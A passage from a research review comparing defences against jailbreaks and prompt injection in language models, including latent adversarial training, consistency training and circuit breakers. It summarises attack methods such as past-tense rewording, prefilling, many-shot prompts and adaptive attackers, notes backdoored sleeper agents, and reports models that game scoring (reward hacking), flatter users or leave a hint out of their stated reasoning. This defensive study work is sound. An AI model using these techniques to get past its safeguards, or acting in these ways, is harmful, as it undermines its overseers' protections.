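Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the sleeper agent problem. Their experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because they knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was and could train the attacker to elicit harmful answers. In Casper and colleagues' experiments, the backdoors produced meaningless strings and the attacker had no target, and latent training sometimes strengthened the backdoors. Knowing the behaviour may be enough when the trigger is unknown, but there is no similar evidence for cases where both are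 unknown. Jailbreaks are easier in this respect because the developer knows what a harmful answer is.

The training also suppresses harmful knowledge more than it erases it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous material about biology and computer security, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of it. The retraining restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance, and 59.9% when the forgetting had included latent training.

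### What later tests found

Other researchers have measured higher attack success rates against models given latent training. When Yu and colleagues tested the released Llama-3-8B model, PAIR succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% in the original tests, although the requests and graders differed. Coalson and Hong measured an average success rate of 2.1%, which is much closer to the original figures.

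In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared both versions of latent training with ReFAT, the less compute-intensive method that removes the refusal direction, and with their own method. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests for Llama-3-8B. The last column is the percentage of 130 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

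| Training of Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Human-written | GPTFuzzer | Adaptive Attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.8 | 62.4 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| Untargeted latent training | 2.5 | 39.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted latent training | 0.0 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 0.0 | 23.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 29.2 |
| Yi and colleagues' method | 0.6 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

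A defence that holds for one set of harmful requests may fail for another, even when the attack method is the same. Targeted latent training seems to protect far better than the untargeted version or ReFAT against "Adaptive Attack", a published method that builds prompts by random search. Despite its name, the method was not designed around these particular defences. But when Yi and colleagues repeated the test on the same trained models with requests from another benchmark, AdvBench, the attack succeeded 67.0% of the time against targeted training, 77.0% against untargeted training and 65.0% against ReFAT.

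Yi and colleagues also found much more over-refusal than the original study suggested. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their retrained Llama-3-8B complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Those requests resembled harmful ones in style, whereas Yi and colleagues chose requests that a cautious model could mistake for harmful ones.

An attacker who can edit activations is harder to stop. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (ICML) reports that an attack that refines such edits raised the success rate from 6% to over 70% on 12 hardened models, including some built to resist changes to their activations. This matters mainly for models with public weights. Casper and colleagues say they train against internal disturbances to prepare for unfamiliar inputs, not for attackers who can edit activations.

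### Calibrating against over-refusal

Yi and colleagues designed their method to reduce over-refusal. Like ReFAT, it starts from the average difference between harmful and harmless activations. It then keeps only the components that vary least across pairs of requests, on the theory that stable components matter most to refusal. During training, the developer subtracts these components from the activations on harmful requests, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

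The calibration happens later, while the model is in use. At each layer, a probe estimates the probability that a request is harmless but dangerous-sounding, as opposed to plainly harmless. If the probability is above a threshold P₀, the method shifts the activation h along the probe's weight vector W, just far enough to bring the probability down to P₀:

shift = (logit(P₀) − W · h − b) / ‖W‖

Here b is a constant in the probe, and logit converts a probability into the probe's score. Suppose the score is 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, and P₀ is 1%, which corresponds to a score of about −4.6. The score has to fall by 9.6, so if W has length 5, the activation moves by about 1.9.

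Calibration cut the refusal rate on harmless requests from 83.1% to 45.0% for Mistral-7B and from 48.5% to 33.1% for Gemma-7B. For Llama-3-8B, the rate was 52.3% without calibration. With calibration, Yi and colleagues report 26.2% in one table and 36.2% in another. All of these rates are at least twice those of the original models.

Calibration had an inconsistent effect on safety. It lowered the success rate of Adaptive Attack on Llama-3-8B from 67.9% to 13.8%, so the training alone had not stopped this attack. On Mistral-7B, it raised the rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. Yi and colleagues attribute the increase to Mistral's weaker safety training and its sensitivity to changes in its activations. Another possible cause is that the probe also shifts the activations of harmful requests, since they trained it only on harmless ones, including some that sound dangerous. On Qwen2-7B, PAIR still succeeded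 73.6% of the time and Adaptive Attack 79.2%, only slightly less often than without a defence.

### Simulating jailbreaks without examples

A targeted attacker needs harmful answers to aim at, and Yi and colleagues' method needs a known difference between requests. Researchers have since looked for ways to find disturbances without either. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 project, searched for changes to an early layer that cause the largest changes in later layers. Using a single prompt, the search found some disturbances that overrode safety training and others that set off backdoors, although the researchers had not specified either behaviour in advance.

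*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at ICML in 2026, builds a defence on searches of this kind. It extrapolates from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses to simulate a variety of jailbroken states. The researchers then train a steering field, a function that shifts activations while the model is running, to move these states back towards refusal and leave harmless requests alone. The model's weights don't change. On three models and six established jailbreak families, attack success rates were mostly below 5%, although the training used no jailbreaks. As training went on, the simulated states covered more of the space occupied by the activations of real jailbreaks, which helps explain why the defence worked against them. But the test used a fixed set of established attacks, and an attacker who knows about the steering field could look for states that it doesn't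 move.

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the model itself against simulated states. They argue that targeted latent training and ReFAT are too narrow, because each uses one disturbance at a time and mostly produces one kind of harmful answer. Their attacker looks for several disturbances at once and maximizes the nuclear norm of the resulting shifts in a deeper layer. The nuclear norm grows when the shifts are longer and when they point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 have a nuclear norm of 4.2 if parallel and 6 if perpendicular.

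Chen and colleagues report that this produced more varied harmful answers and made the trained models more robust to jailbreaks. But they measured variety by the meaning of the answers, and the same failure of refusal can lead to very different answers, such as a story and computer code. Varied answers are therefore only indirect evidence that the training covered different internal weaknesses.

### Plain requests against three kinds of attack

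*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between training with and without named attacks. The researchers choose 20% of the attention heads and train a small function that multiplies each chosen head's output by a factor between one fifth and five, depending on the token. They train the function and the choice of heads together so that the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones as before. This isn't latent adversarial training, because they don't disturb the activations during training or change the model's weights.

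The main experiment used 15 harmless and 15 harmful examples. The harmful ones were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG jailbreaks. The training was then repeated with all 15 harmful examples of a single kind. The table gives each model's attack rejection rate, the percentage of harmful prompts it refused, for nine types of prompt.

| Harmful training examples | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-7B | OpenChat-7B | Vicuna-13B | Gemma-3-27B | Average |
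|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.47 | 61.70 | 43.22 | 77.83 | 85.82 | 71.21 |
| Plain requests only | 98.72 | 93.48 | 93.10 | 98.77 | 98.11 | 96.44 |
| GCG only | 98.87 | 95.93 | 92.96 | 99.29 | 98.87 | 97.18 |
| Human-written only | 99.95 | 97.49 | 94.14 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.32 |
| Five of each | 99.57 | 92.10 | 91.58 | 99.76 | 99.86 | 96.58 |

Training only on plain requests gave an average rejection rate of 96.44%, against 96.58% for training on all three kinds, and over-refusal was nearly the same at about 10%. The version trained on plain requests never saw a jailbreak, so every jailbreak in the test belonged to a held-out family. A high rejection rate alone would not be impressive, since ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed examples reached 96.14%. But those fine-tuned models gave helpful replies to only about a quarter of harmless requests, while *AttentionSwitch* kept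 that share above 97%.

The averages are equal, but the results differed between models. Compared with plain requests, the mixed examples cut the share of harmful prompts that got through by at least two thirds on Llama, Vicuna and Gemma, but increased it on DeepSeek and OpenChat. Five examples are also a very small sample of a family. When Obidov and colleagues used 15 human-written jailbreaks instead, the share that got through was about half that with 15 plain requests. The result therefore shows that a defence can work without named attacks, but it doesn't rule out that named attacks help.

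Six of the nine types of test prompt come from gradient-guided searches for strings of text, so the tests are less varied than they appear. A defence that handles one of these six types may well handle the other five.

Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the defended models, using the versions trained only on plain requests. The models rejected 85.2% of these adaptive attacks on average, compared with 94.7% when jailbreaks from the same two methods had been prepared in advance, so nearly three times as many got through. Against the defended DeepSeek model, each method succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Without a defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 41% of the time on average across the five models, so the defence helped, but considerably less than the test with prepared jailbreaks implied.

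### What a discovered family adds

As in the toy model, a search for unnamed disturbances can't reach jailbreaks that lie beyond its limit, and raising the limit far enough can make harmful requests indistinguishable from harmless ones. An example of such a jailbreak might reveal another difference between harmful and harmless requests that the developer could train the model to use. Finding a new attack family would add nothing to the training, however, if the search already covered everything that family does inside the model.

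Prefilling was a practical example of this in the DeepRefusal experiments. On Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction during training didn't help against it, but adding harmful openings to the training data nearly stopped it. Examples from one named family thus worked where a general disturbance had not. Targeted latent training had reduced prefilling's success rate to 6.8% on the same base model without any such examples, though with a different grader and different requests. A better search for disturbances may therefore partly replace the discovery of new attack families, and how much a new family adds depends on which disturbances the model has already been trained on.

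Knowing a weakness can also reduce the computation needed for training, as in ReFAT, which needs no search. A defence developed without attack examples still needs some for testing. *Steering Beyond the Support* could compare simulated jailbroken states with real ones only because researchers had collected real jailbreaks.

None of these experiments starts with a model that has already had latent adversarial training, adds a newly discovered attack family to its training data, and measures how its resistance to adaptive attacks from other families changes. Until someone does this, the strongest argument for training on a discovered family is that its activations lie outside the region that latent adversarial training has already searched. Developers can check that before they retrain by measuring how far, and in which directions, the new jailbreaks shift the model's activations.

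## Does correcting internal states generalize better than correcting answers?

A developer who has collected examples of a new attack family can use them to teach the model the right answer to each jailbreak or to correct the activations that the jailbreak disturbs. Both methods can use the same examples, so researchers can compare them without giving either more information about the attacks.

### Treating a request and its disguise alike

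Consistency training teaches a model to treat a request the same way whether or not it comes with text that shouldn't matter. Each training example pairs a plain request x with a disguised version x′, such as a jailbreak. The model's own behaviour on x becomes the target for x′, so nobody has to write the correct answers. This works only if the model already handles the plain request well.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) corrects the answer. The developer records the original model's answer y to the plain request, then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the disguised one:

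L_BCT(θ) = −log P_θ(y | x′)

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed BCT to stop misleading hints from swaying a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained GPT-3.5 on one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer. On new sets of questions, the effect of that hint fell by 86%. The effect of eight held-out kinds of bias fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% after further training without any hints. The reductions ranged from 71% to 5%, with the smallest for bias caused by the order of the options, where the prompt contains no misleading text to ignore.

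Activation consistency training (ACT) corrects the activations instead. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced it with this loss:

L_ACT(θ) = average over l and t of ‖h_θ(x′)[l, t] − sg(h_θ₀(x)[l, t])‖²

- h_θ(x′)[l, t] is the residual stream after layer l at token t, when the model in training reads the disguised request.
- h_θ₀(x)[l, t] is the same vector when the original model, with its weights θ₀ fixed, reads the plain request.
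- sg stands for stop-gradient. It makes the second vector a fixed target, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the first.
- ‖·‖² is the squared length of the difference. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at their ends.

ACT does not use answers. When a jailbreak rewords the whole request, the shared ending is only about six tokens of formatting markers, which close the user's message and open the model's reply. These tokens come after everything the user wrote, so their activations can carry information about the whole prompt.

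In the first toy model, a jailbreak moves the activation from (4, 6) to (1, 2), so ACT's loss is 3² + 4² = 25. Latent adversarial training would leave the activation at (1, 2) and teach the later layers to refuse anyway. ACT instead trains the model so that the jailbreak no longer moves the activation.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked that correcting internal states could work. While a small Gemma model read a question with a misleading hint, they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the hint. The model then resisted the hint 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations at only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

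The second toy model, which refuses when the total r − a − b is greater than 4, shows how the two methods can differ. A plain request produces (r, a, b) = (7, 0, 0), and a successful jailbreak from family A produces (5, 2, 0). BCT can stop the jailbreak by restoring r alone, which gives (7, 2, 0) and a total of 5. ACT's loss there is still 4 and reaches zero only when a also returns to 0, which raises the total to 7. If a stronger attack then adds another 2 to a, the total falls to 3 after BCT and the model complies, but after ACT it falls only to 5 and the model still refuses. Against family B, which raises b, the two methods do equally well because neither has learned to lower b. ACT could therefore protect better against stronger attacks of the same kind without protecting any better against other kinds.

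### Models that answer without extended reasoning

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Gemini's extended reasoning switched off. BCT and ACT did about equally well against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

For jailbreaks, each model's training set contained between 830 and 1,330 pairs, all with requests that the model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised. The table gives attack success rates on jailbroken requests from the ClearHarm benchmark, and the percentage of 105 harmless but jailbreak-like prompts that each model answered.

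| Model | Attack success, no training | ACT | BCT | Harmless answered, no training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 | 93.3 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |

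BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT on every model. Averaged over this benchmark and a second one, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time on Gemini after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. BCT also caused more over-refusal, partly because of the choice of training settings. Some other BCT runs on Gemini refused fewer harmless requests but also stopped fewer jailbreaks. The test mixed familiar and unfamiliar types of jailbreak, all prepared in advance, so it doesn't show how well either method works against a held-out family or an adaptive attacker.

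In sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for plain and disguised questions further apart, while ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. So a model can learn to answer correctly even while the disguise changes its activations more. Combining BCT and ACT on Gemini gave a jailbreak success rate of 6.6%, no better than BCT alone.

### Five reasoning models and an attacker that learns

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell repeated the comparison on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer (*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, 2026). BCT has to train on the whole chain of thought and the answer, which often run to thousands of tokens, while ACT still trains only on the few tokens before the reasoning starts.

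Shah and colleagues trained each model on about 100 harmful requests paired with jailbreaks made by PAIR, plus 100 harmless requests. They then tested it on other harmful requests, first with fixed jailbreaks and then with an adaptive attacker. The attacker was a seven-billion-parameter language model, trained from scratch against each defended model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It practised on 15 requests, then made 40 attempts at each of 85 new ones, revising its prompts based on the answers and their scores. The adaptive figures in the table are the percentage of requests, including the practice ones, for which at least one attempt succeeded.

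| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, no defence | ACT | BCT | Adaptive attacker, no defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 51.0 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 97 | 0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 88 | 33 | 57 |

ACT did better than BCT against the adaptive attacker on four models and equally well on GPT-OSS-20B. On Phi-4, BCT stopped every fixed jailbreak but not the adaptive attacker, so testing only on fixed jailbreaks would have favoured the weaker defence. Neither method reliably protected Gemma 4, which still gave harmful answers to a third of the requests after ACT.

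These tests used an adaptive attacker, but its starting examples were PAIR-style jailbreaks like those in the training data, so a patch for that family could also score well. The attacker also failed to find some attacks that work. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, it succeeded on only 36% of requests in 40 attempts each, although fixed jailbreaks had succeeded on 51.0% of a similar set at the first attempt. The 0% rates may therefore overstate how well ACT protects models.

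ACT reduced general ability more than BCT did, lowering scores on a general knowledge test by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. The largest drop was on GPT-OSS-20B, where ACT offered no advantage against the adaptive attacker. Shah and colleagues do not report over-refusal rates for the jailbreak defences, so it isn't clear whether ACT kept the advantage on this measure that it had shown on Gemma and Gemini.

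### The same comparison on prompt injection

Prompt injection suits consistency training because the model should do the user's task as if the hidden instruction weren't there. Shah and colleagues trained the same five models on 500 pairs with simple injections and 500 harmless examples. For the adaptive test, a smaller attacker learned to write text that made the model begin its answer with a particular word. The table gives success rates for fixed and adaptive attacks on one benchmark, AlpacaFarm, and accuracy on a separate set of tasks without injections.

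| Model | Fixed attacks, ACT | BCT | Adaptive attacks, ACT | BCT | Task accuracy, no defence | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 68.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 2.5 | 59.3 | 94.4 | 81.2 | 80.4 | 78.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2 | 17.8 | 49.5 | 42.6 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3 | 27.6 | 37.0 | 57.4 | 88.8 | 72.1 | 86.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0 | 3.1 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.1 |

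The ranking of the two methods reversed on GPT-OSS-20B. BCT was better against fixed attacks, both here and on another benchmark, where 4.4% of attacks succeeded against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. ACT was better against the adaptive attacker, which succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% against BCT. But ACT also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by almost 17 points. Shah and colleagues also measured how often the model ignored the injection and completed the user's task in at least one of eight attempts. The rate was 68.5% with BCT, and 39.8% with either ACT or no defence.

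On Phi-4, BCT resisted the adaptive attacker slightly better than ACT, but the model had almost stopped being able to do the tasks. Settings that kept it useful weakened the defence. On Gemma 4, both defences had nearly perfect results against fixed attacks and failed almost completely against adaptive ones. (Shah and colleagues give 96.3% and 98.1% in one table and 100% for both in another.)

The adaptive figures count the best of eight attempts, but repetition alone can't explain most of the increase on Qwen3-8B. At the 0.7% success rate of fixed attacks against ACT, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed about 5% of the time, far below the 59.3% observed. The attacker had found injections that the training didn't cover. ACT generalized better than BCT on four of the five models, but it didn't come close to stopping an adaptive attacker on any of them.

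### Why the two studies disagree about jailbreaks

In the earlier results, the two methods were roughly comparable on sycophancy, but BCT did clearly better on jailbreaks, though Shah and colleagues describe the methods as roughly comparable on both. Adaptive testing alone doesn't explain the shift in ACT's favour, because ACT also did better against fixed jailbreaks on three of the five reasoning models.

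One possible reason is the amount of data. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that BCT needed at least 2,000 examples before it significantly reduced the effect of a misleading hint. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks of only 164 requests, and attack success on ClearHarm stayed at about 50%. Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model with more data, although the tests weren't identical. A comparison with 100 pairs may therefore put BCT at a disadvantage, but it is still realistic for a newly discovered attack family, since the developer may have only a few examples.

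Shah and colleagues favour reasoning as the explanation, and they tested it directly. For jailbreaks that the undefended model had answered, they copied its reasoning, which concluded that it should comply, into the defended model and had that model write the final answer. Models trained with ACT refused at least 98% of the time, while most models trained with BCT followed the copied reasoning and gave harmful answers. Qwen3-8B trained with ACT refused all 82 requests even when the copied text included the first sentence of a harmful answer.

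BCT seems to have linked refusal to the chain of thought before it, so replacing the reasoning removes the refusal. ACT sets up the refusal before the reasoning begins, apparently along a new refusal direction. Training included no copied reasoning, so this is some evidence that ACT generalizes to an attack method held out of training, though the jailbreaks were of a familiar kind. Nobody has yet run both methods on one model with reasoning on and off, which would show how much of the difference comes from reasoning.

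### Attacks that ACT can't learn from

ACT needs tokens that appear in both versions of a prompt and have different activations in each. Prefilling doesn't provide them because the attacker's text comes after the request. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations on the request are the same with or without the attack.

Gautam and colleagues found that ACT failed when they used prefilling examples for training. On Llama-3.1-8B, prefilling raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 52 percentage points before training, 50 after ACT and zero after BCT. On Gemma 3 27B, ACT made the increase larger, from 36 to 80 points, while BCT again reduced it to zero. This is compatible with the copied-reasoning experiment, where ACT training used disguised requests, and text was added after them only in the test.

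ACT's advantage can also disappear when the test takes a different form. In the same study, ACT reduced the effect of misleading hints on held-out questions to 4% of its original size, averaged over five models, while BCT reduced it only to 78%. But on a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, ACT lowered the rate of agreement from 90% to 80%, and BCT lowered it to 78%. Most of the sycophancy remained with both methods, since a rate of 50% on this benchmark would mean none.

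Both methods copy the model's behaviour on plain requests, including its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied them to models deliberately trained to misbehave. Both methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Both also increased sycophancy, but the increase was significant only with ACT.

Training on answers can also hide a weakness from someone reading the model's reasoning. Imran and colleagues found that when a misleading hint still changed the model's answer after BCT, the model mentioned the hint less often than before. The answers used for training did not mention a hint, so BCT had trained the model to leave it out. Imran and colleagues expect the same risk with ACT but tested for it only with BCT.

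### Pushing harmful activations away

ACT moves activations towards a known target, the state that a plain request produces. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which push activations away from the states that produce harmful answers. The training examples are harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, so the developer needs no jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues reasoned that any successful attack must make the model produce such an answer, and so must produce similar activations.

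Their loss has two terms:

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h₀(s), h(s))) + c₂ · ‖h₀(r) − h(r)‖

Here s is a harmful text, r is a text on which the model should behave as before, and h₀ and h are the activations of the original model and the model in training. The first term is smallest when the new activations on s are at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the old ones. For example, if a harmful text originally produced the activation (4, 6), a new activation of (6, −4) would minimize this term. The second term penalizes changes to the activations on r. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with the two weights equal.

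On Llama-3-8B, this defence cut the average success rate across nine attacks and plain harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%. The rate for GCG fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and the rate for prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. None of these attacks was in the training data, and the model lost almost no performance on general tests. But adaptive attackers got past the defence every time in the later tests by Nasr and colleagues.

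ACT hasn't yet been tested against an equally broad set of attackers. Shah and colleagues studied models of up to about 20 billion parameters, took their training jailbreaks from one method, and used reinforcement learning for every adaptive attack. Their attackers could send prompts and learn from the results but couldn't use the defended model's gradients. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to those gradients might get past ACT.

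## After a jailbreak is patched, do its relatives still work?

Most of the defences so far start from a change in the model's activations. In practice, developers often start from a jailbreak that a user, a human tester or an automated attacker has found, and retrain on its text without looking inside the model. This retraining is a baseline for training on attacks found through internal features. Tracing a jailbreak to an internal weakness takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if the resulting training stops more of the jailbreak's relatives than training on its text would.

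A jailbreak's closest relatives use the same method on a new request, and its most distant ones come from attack families left out of the patch's training data. Tests of patches differ mainly in how distant a relative they include.

### A patch for past-tense requests

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that many chat models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it in the past tense. They retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse both, using 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, along with a varying number of ordinary conversations.

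For the test, they made 20 attempts at each of 50 other harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one answer harmful. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
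| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

Every retrained version learned from the same 394 refusals, so the over-refusal rate depended on how many ordinary conversations were mixed in, from about 19,000 when refusals made up 2% of the training data to about 900 when they made up 30%. A developer who rushes out a patch with little ordinary data could stop the jailbreak but make the model much less useful. The success rates of zero are also less certain than they look, because no successes on 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 6% by the rule of three.

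This is the weakest kind of generalization, to new requests in the same form. Before retraining, future-tense rewording worked on 25% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no future-tense results for the retrained models, so it's unclear whether the patch stopped even this close relative.

They suspect that refusal doesn't carry over between tenses because models represent past and present differently. By contrast, two translations of a request seem to produce similar activations, which would explain why safety training in English often works in other languages. They didn't measure activations to check this. If they are right, a developer could predict which relatives of a jailbreak a patch will cover by comparing their activations with those of the original.

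Newer models can also resist an old attack while remaining vulnerable to a different one. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion reused GCG suffixes computed on another model, the attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Under the same grader, requests reworded in the past tense succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o against such suffixes, but the suffixes could also have failed because they suited GPT-3.5 Turbo better.

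### Delaying an attack that grows with length

Many-shot jailbreaking exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The attack becomes more effective as the number of examples grows. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, described this growth with a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly extra examples help the attacker, and K is a floor. Suppose K is 0, C is 8 and α is 0.5. With 64 examples the right side is 8/√64, or 1, so the harmful answer has a probability of about 37%. If retraining doubles C to 16, the attacker needs 256 examples to reach the same probability, four times as many. If retraining instead lowers α to 0, extra examples don't help the attacker.

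Anil and colleagues found that retraining raised the starting level but left α largely unchanged. They fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers to attacks with up to ten examples, then tested it on attacks with up to 30. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of attack had a similar effect on an early version of Claude Instant. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, says that fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

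A delay could be enough if the developer also limits prompt length, but that makes the model less useful. Attackers can also combine many-shot jailbreaking with another method so that it needs fewer examples. In one test, adding a warning to the prompt before and after the attack worked better than retraining. It lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, although Anil and colleagues left the effect on ordinary use for later work.

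In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more hopeful result by retraining an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks paired with proper answers. Adding more examples to the attack prompt then helped the attacker much less or not at all, even on two sets of harmful requests that were not in the training data. On the longest attacks, the share of appropriate answers rose to at least 96%, from between 3% and 79% depending on the dataset and grader. The model also refused fewer harmless requests.

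Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their retrained model's generalization to the variety of its training data. Half of the attacks used improvised speaker labels instead of the model's usual ones, and a model retrained without such examples didn't generalize beyond its training set. This suggests that a patch can cover more relatives if the developer varies the form of the known attack.

But Anil and colleagues tested attacks up to three times as long as those in training, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested none longer than those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery's extrapolation for one dataset suggests that jailbreaks would start working again at about 256 examples, which would take four times as much text as their model can process. So here too, retraining may only have increased the number of examples the attack needs, to more than the experiment could test. Larger models may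 also be harder to protect, since Anil and colleagues found that they learn faster from examples in a prompt.

### From one observed jailbreak to a thousand imitations

A developer who has just discovered a jailbreak may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could generate more examples from that one. They took one successful jailbreak from each of six published methods, including PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. They then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model make 1,000 attempts to imitate each jailbreak for other harmful requests.

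The researchers used the imitations to retrain Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier that reads each prompt and decides whether to block it. They left the chat model unchanged. The classifier's training data also included harmless prompts, and they set its threshold to keep the refusal rate close to the original.

Across three chat models, this reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same six methods by an average of 99.6%. For variants absent from training, such as a many-shot attack with more examples or a cipher attack with a different code, the reduction was 93.6%. These are relative reductions, so of 1,000 attacks of each type that would have succeeded before, about four of the familiar type and 64 of the variants would still succeed.

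The imitations accounted for much of the protection. When the researchers trained the classifier only on copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across familiar attacks and variants. With 1,000 imitations per method, the average fell to about 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues also tried a defence that checks prompts against text patterns written by a language model. Given one observed jailbreak per method, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than fifteen, but its effect weakened much more on the variants than the retrained classifier's did. Matching wording therefore works mostly as a patch, while the classifier apparently learned something about each method that still applied when the attack's form changed.

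Even so, every variant used one of the six methods that the classifier had already encountered. The benchmark has no other methods to test it on, and the classifier could fail on a new one, as the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained often did. The test attacks also came from a fixed collection, so no attacker adapted to the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the defence may be able to exploit its weaknesses.

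Retraining a classifier also leaves the chat model behind it unchanged, so any jailbreak that gets past the classifier works as well as it did before. And somebody has to notice the first successful attack and respond before it causes serious harm. Peng and colleagues therefore consider the approach better suited to misuse where each failure does little damage than to cases where a single answer could be disastrous.

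### Training attacker and defender in rounds

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) let the attacker respond to a patch. Their defender began as a model already trained with circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues' method of pushing activations away from harmful states. The attacker, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, started with strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaking.

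In each round, the attacker analysed its failures, proposed new attacks and trained on the ones that succeeded. The researchers then trained the defender to refuse the successful attacks, mixing in ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. They started each round of this training from the original defender rather than the previous round's version, so that it would forget less.

They ran two rounds and tested each stage on 100 harmful requests left out of training. The attacker had eight attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed.

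| Defender | Attacker | Requests with a successful attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 55 |
| Original | After its first training | 73 |
| Retrained once | After its first training | 4 |
| Retrained once | After its second training | 9 |
| Retrained twice | After its second training | 7 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the first retraining. The difference between 9% and 7% is only two requests, so the second retraining may not have helped against this attacker. The attacker also gained little from its second training, which could mean the patch covered many of the strategies it could generate.

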